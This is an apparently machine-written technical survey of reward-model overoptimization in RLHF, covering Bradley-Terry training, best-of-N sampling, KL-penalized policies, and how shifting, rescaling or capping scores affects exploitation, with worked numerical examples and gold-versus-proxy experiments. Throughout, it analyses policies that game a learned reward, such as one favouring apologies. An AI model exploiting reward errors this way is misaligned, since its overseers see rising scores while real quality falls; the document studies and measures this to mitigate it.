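# Reward margins, calibration and score scale: do they decide how easily a reward model is exploited?

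## Reward models, pairwise training and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person or another AI model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model, which assigns a single number to any prompt and response. Finally, they sample new responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In this last step the language model is called the "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for whatever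 chooses the actions.

In that last step, the reward model, rather than a person, scores the responses. Its scores are estimates based on a limited set of comparisons, so training can push the policy toward responses whose scores are too high. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. In a case study from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies.

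Some remedies for overoptimization limit how large a reward model's scores grow, widen or narrow the score gaps between responses, or match those gaps to how often people prefer one response to another. Whether this makes the model harder to exploit depends on what a score means and how one measures the damage from exploitation.

### What a score means

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. To connect these numbers with people's choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and says that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

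P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = σ(Δr), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(Δr), with Δr as the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. A few values show how the score gap Δr reads as a probability:

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted chance that the chosen response wins | Loss |
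|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | 25% | 1.39 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 3.00 | 95% | 0.05 |

Each extra point in the gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so a gap of 1.10 means odds of three to one and a gap of 3 means about twenty to one.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 thus means nothing on its own, and the loss does not determine how it compares with a 4 on another prompt.

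Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the loss but not which response in a pair scores higher. For example, suppose a hundred pairs each have a score gap of 1.10, and the higher-scored response wins 75 of them, as the model predicts. The average loss is 0.56. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but widens the gap to 2.20, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 90%. With the same 75 wins, the average loss rises to 0.66. The scale of the scores reflects only how confident the model is, and in this example the loss is lowest at the scale that matches the real win rate. Training on a finite set of pairs may not stop at that scale, because scores can keep growing.

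### Using the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training. It draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters here, so adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the outcome.

Researchers measure how much optimization a given N applies by the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting policy. To compute it, they take the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and average this over responses from the new policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formula for best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N. Keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats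 (the unit for natural logarithms), and keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

The other route changes the policy itself. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), moves the policy in many small steps towards higher reward, and the reward it works with is generally not the bare score. Developers subtract a price for leaving the starting policy π₀:

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

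Averaged over responses, the penalized reward in PPO is the mean score minus β times the KL divergence. The coefficient β is measured in score points per nat, so the scale of the scores affects PPO in a way it does not affect best-of-N.

A toy example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how either route can go wrong. The starting policy produces five possible outputs, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true rewards are 0, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10, and their learned scores are 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. The scores are nearly right for the three common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones, which is where one would expect errors if the training comparisons came from the starting policy. The starting policy earns a true reward of 0.3085. Mild optimization shifts probability to the third output, and true reward rises to about 0.67.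 Further optimization shifts probability to the fourth and fifth outputs, and true reward drops to 0.40. Selecting the best of ever more samples brings true reward close to 0.10, because the fifth output is selected almost every time.

Here the reward model scores the output that the policy eventually settles on only 0.20 higher than the best output. A small error like this delays the policy's shift to the worse output, but enough optimization pressure still causes it.

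### The gold-and-proxy experiment

The true rewards are unknown for a real language model. Measuring overoptimization would take enough human judgments to detect small differences between the policy's responses at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward, called the gold reward. They sampled pairs of responses and labeled the one with the higher gold score as the winner. Of 100,000 such comparisons, they held out 10% for validation. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and the scores of these models are the proxy reward. Then they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy,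 using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked both rewards. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that varied it.

Reward model scores have no natural zero or common unit, so Gao and colleagues had to align the proxy and gold scores before plotting them together. They shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. They also multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that its predicted probabilities fitted the gold model's. The proxies needed this correction because their training labels recorded only which response won, so a pair the gold model rated 51 to 49 looked the same as one it rated 99 to 1. All the rescaling came after the optimization runs, so this experiment does not compare policies trained on corrected and uncorrected scores.

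The gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Plotted against the distance d = √KL, the curves fitted two simple formulas:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a is the early gain and b is the rate at which the gain wears away (Gao and colleagues write α and β). For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/2b with a height of a²/4b, and the policy is back at its starting quality at d = a/b, twice as far out. One caption in the paper labels a/2b as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) with a height of b·e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. This second formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right at the start of training, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

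Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they later ran N up to 60,000. The formula describes averages over many prompts, though, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of a hundred, it was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score was back up at 0.55.

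Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus such noise. Selecting for a high proxy then selects partly for favorable noise, so the expected gold reward rises by only Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each point of proxy. If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, that is two thirds of a point. Multiplying the proxy by two thirds would make its predictions correct on average without changing which response wins, but the gold reward never declines in this model. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses so unlike the training comparisons that patterns the proxy has learned, such as longer answers being better, no longer hold. They offer this as an interpretation of b and did not test it separately. If they are right, correcting the scale alone would fix the proxy's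 overstatement but would not prevent the fall.

With 90,000 training comparisons, b fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and in the reinforcement-learning runs the same value of a fit all proxy sizes. More comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but the effect did not follow a simple formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data helped, but four passes over the same data did not. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

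Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxy reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of how they reached that loss, and found weak support for this. Validation loss depends on both the order a model gives the responses and its confidence in that order, so this finding doesn't show which of the two affects robustness.

Coste and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they repeated the design with open models in place of OpenAI's private ones. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five reward models and scored each response pessimistically, either by the lowest of the five scores or with a penalty for disagreement among the models. This removed overoptimization under best-of-N, and under PPO when they added a small KL penalty.

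### Measuring exploitability

The exploitability of a reward model is the amount of gold reward lost when a policy optimizes the proxy, compared with other reward models at equal KL divergence. One can read it off the curves in three places:

- the peak gold reward, which is the best real quality that optimization against this proxy reaches (a²/4b in the best-of-N formula);
- the KL divergence at that peak, which says how far the policy can move before more optimization does harm (a²/4b²);
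- the gap between proxy and gold reward beyond the peak, which says how far the score overstates the quality of the optimized policy.

These need not agree. A reward model that doubles both a and b doubles the peak and leaves its position unchanged.

The gap between proxy and gold reward depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling a proxy's scores generally widens the gap, although best-of-N still picks exactly the same responses. Gaps are therefore comparable only when the proxy and gold rewards are on a common scale. Gao and colleagues used the gold model's preference probabilities to do this. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies legal reasoning, instead estimates a conversion factor from the first tenth of the training run, assuming that the two rewards still move together there. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that comparing mean rewards misses disagreement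 among the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most, so it standardizes the two rewards and compares their whole distributions.

Comparisons at equal KL divergence are meaningful only within one optimization method. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward.

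### Overoptimization in 2026

The problem persists in models larger than the small ones Gao and colleagues studied. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons M, which the earlier work had left open. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and scored 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts.

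Their theory gives two upper limits on how much gold reward a policy can gain, assuming a simplified world where gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. First, a policy within a KL budget K cannot gain more than s√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can give the policy information about only that many candidates. The best of 2M random draws lies about s√(2 log(2M)) above the average, or somewhat less if only a fraction of the responses suits any given prompt. The smaller of the two limits applies, so the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Five hundred times as many comparisons add about 6.2 nats.

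The measured peaks fitted growth with √log M well. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80% for growth with √M and 57% for growth with M. Growth with log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish it from √log M for that proxy. The tests were clearer for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and an idealized calculation of what KL-penalized training would give, with no reinforcement-learning run and no human judges. They trained every proxy with the ordinary pairwise loss, so the result sets a limit on what a given amount of data can achieve but does not show whether a different loss would get closer to that limit.

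More accurate reward models are not always safer to optimize against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies judges that read two stories and name the better one without giving a score. At every size tested, judges that wrote out their reasoning first agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered directly. But policies trained on the direct judges' verdicts reached a higher peak under the gold model in seven of eight matched settings. From peak to end of training, policies trained with direct judges lost an average of 60 Elo points (a rating computed from wins and losses), compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges.

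The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so this comparison is not clean. Also, when a different model compared the policies' best outputs, it favored the direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. Still, the comparison is consistent with *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. The size and shape of the scores may explain some of the variation in policy quality that accuracy does not.

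### Two kinds of flatness

One candidate is flatness, which can mean that a reward model's score gaps between different responses to a prompt are small. It can also mean that harmless edits, such as rewording a sentence or adding a polite phrase, hardly change the score.

Suppose a good answer outscores a poor one by 2 points, and adding an apology to the poor answer raises its score by 2.5. Dividing all scores by ten reduces these differences to 0.2 and 0.25, but best-of-N still picks the poor answer with the apology. A second reward model might keep the 2-point gap between the answers but add only 0.1 for the apology, so best-of-N would pick the good answer even though the scores are far apart. Because dividing the scores also shrinks the effect of every edit, a small score change after an edit indicates robustness only if it is small relative to the ordinary gaps between responses.

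## What shifting, rescaling and reshaping a reward does to the policy

The outcome of training with a KL penalty depends on the scale of the scores, because β is the number of score points subtracted per unit of KL divergence. A formula for the best policy under this penalty gives the size of that effect. It also gives the effects of adding constants to the scores, varying their scale from prompt to prompt, and capping them.

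### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt x, training with a KL penalty aims for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where both sums run over all responses y. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting a model's answers to individual users, derives the solution step by step. The probabilities must add up to one, which brings in a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier). At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

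r(x, y) − β · (log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + 1) + λ = 0.

So log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] equals r(x, y)/β plus a term that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials, and choosing that term so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. The formula is easier to read as a comparison of two responses, where Z(x) drops out:

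π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] · exp(Δr/β).

The policy's new odds of choosing one response over another are its old odds multiplied by e for every β points of score gap. Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ 75% of the time and the scores match this, with a gap of 1.10. At β = 1, the odds of y₁ over y₂ triple. At β = 0.1, they grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. As β grows, the policy stays close to its starting point, and as β shrinks to zero, it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response that the starting policy can produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

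Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, used this solution to follow the KL divergence and the true reward as β falls, for a short list of possible responses. (They write λ for 1/β, and their printed formula for the true reward has an extra factor of λ.) Let t = 1/β stand for the optimization pressure. Differentiating with respect to t gives three rates, each computed over the responses that the policy currently produces:

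- the mean proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy scores;
- the KL divergence rises at t times that variance;
- the mean gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and gold.

The gold reward therefore starts to fall when, among the responses the policy now produces, the higher-scoring ones are no longer better on average.

All of this describes the optimal policy for the penalized objective. In practice, PPO and similar algorithms optimize surrogates for that objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, and most runs end before they reach the optimum.

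### Adding a constant

If a reward model adds b(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, each response's unnormalized probability and Z(x) are both multiplied by exp(b(x)/β), which cancels. The best policy is therefore the same for any offset, even one that differs from prompt to prompt.

The pairwise loss ignores these offsets too, so nothing in training determines them. A reward model's scores vary both between prompts and between responses to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that the between-prompt share of this variation can take any value from zero up to one without changing the loss, the accuracy or any ranking within a prompt. Training on absolute ratings does constrain this share, because the loss rises when scores drift away from the ratings.

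Unlike the formula, PPO can be affected by per-prompt offsets. It trains a second model, the value function, to predict the reward for a prompt, and updates the policy using the difference between the actual reward and this prediction. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, proved that two reward models which differ only by per-prompt offsets can lead PPO to different updates when the value function starts from the same point, because the offsets affect the updates until the value function has learned them. Their algorithm, P3O, samples two responses per prompt and uses only the difference between their scores, so offsets cancel at every step. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57% of comparisons. P3O also drops the value function and treats the whole response as one action, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came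 from removing offsets.

### Multiplying every score

Multiplying all scores by a positive number c turns exp(r/β) into exp(cr/β), which is the same as keeping the scores and dividing β by c. Doubling the scores therefore has the same effect as halving β, and dividing them by a temperature T has the same effect as multiplying β by T.

A developer may calibrate a reward model by fitting one temperature so that the predicted preference rates match the real ones. In the formula, this amounts to choosing a value of β, so the calibrated scores can only produce policies that the original scores would also produce at some other β. This kind of calibration therefore can't fix a reward model that leads to bad policies at every β.

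Scaling up the reward and lowering β are equivalent at the optimum, but not always in a real training run. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this with reference resets, in which developers periodically replace the starting policy in the KL penalty with the current one. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another exp(r/β), so k rounds at β should equal one round at β/k. The proxy reward matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β, which the formula cannot explain. The paper looks for the cause in the path that training takes.

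### Scales that differ between prompts

A reward model can use a wide range of scores on one prompt and a narrow range on another. By the same algebra, multiplying the scores for prompt x by s(x) has the same effect as changing that prompt's coefficient from β to β/s(x).

Suppose two prompts each have two equally likely responses, with a score gap of 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, and β = 1. The policy moves from 50/50 to 73/27 on the first prompt, at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats, and to 95/5 on the second, at 0.50 nats. The second prompt accounts for 82% of the total KL divergence. This happens because, at the optimum, the last bit of KL divergence on every prompt raises the mean score by β points per nat, and a wider score gap lets the policy move further before the gain falls to that rate.

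Whether this is a good use of the KL budget depends on why the gaps differ. If people really choose 95 to 5 on one prompt and 73 to 27 on the other, the policy should change more where they agree more. If they agree equally on both prompts, the extra change comes only from the reward's scale. A single temperature cannot correct it, because it scales both gaps by the same factor.

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. The method divides a fixed amount of reward among each prompt's sampled responses. By the paper's analysis, the push towards rewarded responses then has strength 1/(kβ), where k is smaller for harder prompts. With a single β, the policy sharpens more on hard prompts, and easy prompts stop producing ever sharper updates.

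### Reshaping the scores

Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores, such as a square root or a logarithm, keeps the responses in the same order. But unless the function only shifts and rescales the scores, it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and the policy depends on those gaps. Capping is similar, except that it makes all scores above the cap equal.

The starting policy gives a plain answer with probability 0.90, a good answer with probability 0.09 and a bad answer with probability 0.01. The gold scores are 0, 1 and −2. The proxy is right about the plain and good answers, with scores of 0 and 1, but it gives the rare bad answer a 4. At β = 1 the calculation is:

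| Answer | Starting probability | Proxy | Gold | Probability × e^proxy | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.532 |
| Good | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.145 |
| Bad | 0.01 | 4 | −2 | 0.546 | 0.323 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | Z = 1.691 | 1.000 |

The mean gold reward falls from 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07 at the start to 0.145 − 2 × 0.323 = −0.50. The KL divergence is the mean proxy score divided by β, minus log Z, which is 1.436 − 0.525 = 0.91 nats.

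Two ways of making these scores flatter lead to almost the same KL divergence. Capping them at 2 gives 0, 1 and 2, and multiplying them by 0.57 gives 0, 0.57 and 2.28.

| Scores (plain, good, bad) | β | New probabilities | KL divergence | Mean gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 0.532, 0.145, 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.50 |
| 0, 0.57, 2.28 | 1 | 0.778, 0.138, 0.085 | 0.125 | −0.03 |
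| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.739, 0.201, 0.061 | 0.124 | 0.08 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.426, 0.315, 0.259 | 0.917 | −0.20 |

Rescaling limits the damage only by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. No multiplier helps here, and the mean gold reward stays at 0.07 for very small multipliers and falls as they grow. The cap cuts the bad answer's lead over the good one from 3 points to 1 but keeps the good answer's full lead over the plain one, so the capped scores give a better policy at the same KL divergence.

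The improvement over the starting policy is tiny and depends on the optimization pressure. At β = 0.5, the policy with capped scores moves as far as the one with the original scores did at β = 1, and the gold reward drops to −0.20, which is better than −0.50 but still well below the start. As β approaches zero, the policy converges on the bad answer under either set of scores, because that answer still has the highest score after capping. The example is also built in a way that favors capping, since its only error is a high score on a bad answer. If the rare answer had deserved its 4, capping would have lost a real gain.

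Capping is one of many ways to transform a reward. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how to train a policy that will later be used with a known sampling procedure, such as best-of-N. They proved that for any such procedure, there is a transformed reward whose ordinary KL-penalized optimum is the best policy for that use. Their method builds the transform on rank calibration, which replaces each score with the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower.

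### Why best-of-N ignores all of this

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the same response after any strictly increasing transform, even if the transform differs between prompts. The pick can change if a transform creates ties, as when a cap makes two unequal scores equal.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derived the exact probabilities. If F(y) is the chance that a draw from the starting policy scores lower than y, and no two responses share a score, then best-of-N returns y with probability

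(F(y) + π₀(y))^N − F(y)^N.

The scores enter only through F, which depends on their order. When each response has a low probability, the expression is close to N · F(y)^(N−1) · π₀(y). This has the same form as the KL-penalized optimum, with β = 1 and (N − 1) · log F(y) in place of the score. Best-of-N therefore acts like KL-penalized training on a reward that keeps the order of the original scores but not the gaps between them.

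In the three-answer example, best-of-10 returns the plain answer with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, the good answer with probability 0.99¹⁰ − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.556, and the bad answer with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096. The mean gold reward is 0.36, whether the scores are original, rescaled or capped at 2. The KL divergence is 0.90 nats (the standard formula gives 1.40, but it assumes that the same response never comes up twice). At almost the same KL divergence, KL-penalized training on the original scores gave a mean gold reward of −0.50. That training multiplied the bad answer's odds against the plain one by e⁴, about 55, whereas best-of-N uses only the ranking, in which the bad answer is one place above the good one. With N = 100, however, best-of-N returns the bad answer 63% of the time, and the mean gold reward falls to −0.90.

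Amini and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to imitate best-of-N, so that it too would be unaffected by the reward's scale. On a task of steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, their method produced half of the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, more than PPO did. The same sentiment classifier provided both the training reward and the evaluation score, so the experiment did not measure overoptimization.

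Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so recalibrating the scores without reordering them cannot stop overoptimization. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved that the gold reward of best-of-N can fall as N grows only if gold reward falls somewhere as rank rises. For large N, the part of the ranking that matters is the very top, since at N = 64 nearly half of the selected responses come from the highest-scoring 1%.

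They also extended the argument that independent, normally distributed noise never makes the gold reward decline. If the gold reward is bounded, it levels off under noise with somewhat heavier tails (the Laplace distribution). Under noise with much heavier tails, where extreme errors are fairly common, it rises and then falls back to its starting average. Normally distributed noise can also make the gold reward decline if the noise is largest on bad responses, because the highest scores then go to bad responses with large positive errors. In one such simulation, the gold reward under best-of-N declined even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

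The decline was uncommon on real data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model in a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt, and the few failures were all in code generation. In a separate test on math problems, they gave the Tulu reward model the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64, and at N = 256 it was 6 percentage points below its peak. The candidate answers were the same with and without the questions, so the loss came entirely from the change in ranking.

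Unlike standard best-of-N, some variants depend on the reward's scale. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) divides the scores of the n responses by a temperature, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely. As n grows, the result approaches the KL-penalized optimum, with the temperature acting as β.

### What happened when Gao and colleagues varied the penalty

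If scale and β are interchangeable, an experiment that varies β also tests a global change of scale. Gao and colleagues ran such an experiment with a proxy and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same regardless of the penalty. A higher penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, which is why they compare it to early stopping. However, the penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold was larger with a penalty.

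The formula explains the higher proxy reward, because no policy at the same KL divergence has a higher mean proxy score than the KL-penalized optimum. A penalty should therefore give more proxy reward per nat, though the formula does not guarantee more gold reward. Multiplying all scores by a constant should also move the policy along its curve without raising the curve. Gao and colleagues did not rescale the rewards, used one pair of model sizes, and warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

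Interventions other than rescaling can raise the gold reward reached at a given distance from the starting policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that estimates which responses the reward model can score reliably and steers the policy away from the rest. Under the KL penalties, gold reward rose consistently only near the starting policy, while the other method avoided overoptimization at larger distances. Rescaling the reward cannot do this, because it doesn't distinguish reliable high scores from unreliable ones.

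### What real training adds

Most open-source PPO code subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation before it applies the KL penalty, according to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025). This removes any global multiplier, since doubling the scores also doubles their standard deviation, and β is then measured in standard deviations per nat. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) normalizes with statistics from the starting policy, so that different reward models are comparable, and then trains with β at 0.01 and 0.02. In the formula, β = 0.01 would multiply by e¹⁰⁰ the odds of a response over one that scores one standard deviation lower. Training never gets near such a policy, so the final policy depends on the number and size of the training steps.

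Normalization does not correct the shape of the scores, and it can increase the effect of an error. In the three-answer example, the standard deviation under the starting policy is 0.48, because the bad answer is too rare to add much to it. Dividing by 0.48 roughly doubles the scores, so at β = 1 the bad answer gets 96% of the probability and the mean gold reward falls to −1.90.

When scores are clipped, rescaling them first can change the shape of the reward because it changes which scores the cap affects. Doubling the scores and capping them at 2 is the same as capping the original scores at 1 and then doubling them. In the example, doubling the scores before the cap gives the good and bad answers the same score of 2, so they keep their starting odds of nine to one, and the mean gold reward is 0.32. If the scores are halved instead, the cap never applies and the mean gold reward is 0.00.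 The reward model, the cap and β are the same in both cases.

Rescaling a reward also changes how fast the policy trains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce, training with small steps is slow, however accurately the model ranks them. The time needed for a given gain is at least proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. Dividing all scores by ten cuts their variance by a factor of 100, which raises this minimum by a factor of about 4.6. Plain gradient ascent without a KL penalty would take ten times as long. If every run stops after the same number of steps, the policy with the flatter reward may look more robust only because it has trained less.

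Some parts of the training setup reduce the effect of reward scale. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has almost no effect. For this reason, Gao and colleagues suggest that rescaling would probably not have changed their reinforcement-learning runs, nearly all of which had no KL penalty. With a penalty, multiplying only the reward by a constant changes the balance between the two, and Adam cannot cancel that change. Early PPO implementations also compensated for scale by adjusting β during training to hit a target KL divergence. Lambert writes that most current ones keep β fixed.

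### The equal-KL rule

Comparing two reward models at the same β is unfair if their score scales differ. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the original scores lead to a gold reward of −0.50, and the same scores multiplied by 0.57 lead to −0.03. The rescaled model would look much harder to exploit, although it contains the same information and the same error. At equal KL divergence, the original and rescaled scores give the same result, but the capped scores still do better because the cap changed their shape.

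Reward models can be compared fairly by their gold reward at the same KL divergence, using the same optimization method for all of them. This requires training against each model at several values of β, or saving the policy at several points in each run, and measuring the KL divergence and gold reward each time. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) similarly compares two training algorithms by varying the KL coefficient and plotting the reward model's score against the KL divergence. The two algorithms' results are nearly the same, but the plot uses only the proxy reward, so it does not show which algorithm overoptimizes less.

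Wu and colleagues' experiments show that comparing policies by reward can mislead when it ignores how far each policy has moved from the starting policy. They also trained a policy with an online version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses. The reward model rated this policy about equal to P3O's, with a win rate of 49.5%, but GPT-4 preferred it in only 45.4% of comparisons. The DPO policy had moved considerably further from the starting policy than P3O's had.

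Two policies can have the same average KL divergence but differ in how much they moved on each prompt. In the two-prompt example, the gaps of 1 and 3 gave a total of 0.61 nats, and two gaps of about 1.9 would give the same total, split evenly between the prompts. Comparing reward models whose scale varies from prompt to prompt therefore also requires the KL divergence on each prompt.

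## Why scores grow in training, and penalties on their size

Scaling up a reward model's scores has the same effect on the ideal policy as lowering β, so it matters where the scale comes from. The pairwise loss has a best scale only if the model leaves some training pairs in the wrong order. If the model can order every pair correctly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its scores.

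### When the loss has a best scale

Suppose a developer multiplies all of a trained model's scores by c. The loss on a pair with score gap Δr becomes log(1 + e^(−cΔr)). As c grows, this falls towards zero for a correctly ordered pair and rises by about |Δr| per unit of c for a misordered one. A single misordered pair therefore makes the total loss grow without limit, so the loss is lowest at some finite c. If there are no misordered pairs, the loss keeps falling as c grows.

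If all pairs have gaps of the same size and a share q of them are in the right order, the gap with the lowest loss is log(q/(1 − q)):

| Share of training pairs in the right order | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |
| 100% | none |

Noisy labels keep the scores finite only if the model cannot fit the noise. If two annotators disagree about the same pair, no scores can fit both labels, so the best score gap is finite. If each pair has one label, a flexible enough model can fit even the mistaken labels. People might prefer the chosen type of response only 75% of the time, but the training set then looks as if they always do.

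### Gradient descent on separable pairs

The simplest case to analyze is a reward model in which only the last linear layer, or head, learns. The language model below it stays frozen and produces a hidden state vector h for each response. With head weights w, the score gap is w · (h_c − h_r), where h_c is the hidden state of the chosen response and h_r that of the rejected one. Training the head is ordinary logistic regression on the difference vectors h_c − h_r. The pairs are linearly separable if some w scores the chosen response above the rejected one in every pair.

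Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied gradient descent on this problem without any penalty on the weights. The length of w grows without limit, but its direction converges to the one that makes the smallest training gap as large as possible for weights of a given length. Statisticians call this the maximum-margin direction. (The margin in this name is a geometric distance, unrelated to a margin term in the loss.)

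Scores grow slowly because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. For a single pair whose difference vector has length 1, training from zero in very small steps gives a gap z that satisfies z + e^z = t + 1 after training time t. The gap is 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 points. The direction of w also converges slowly, at a rate of 1/log t. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that this also holds for large constant step sizes. The components of w at right angles to the maximum-margin direction settle at finite values, so only the component along that direction grows without limit.

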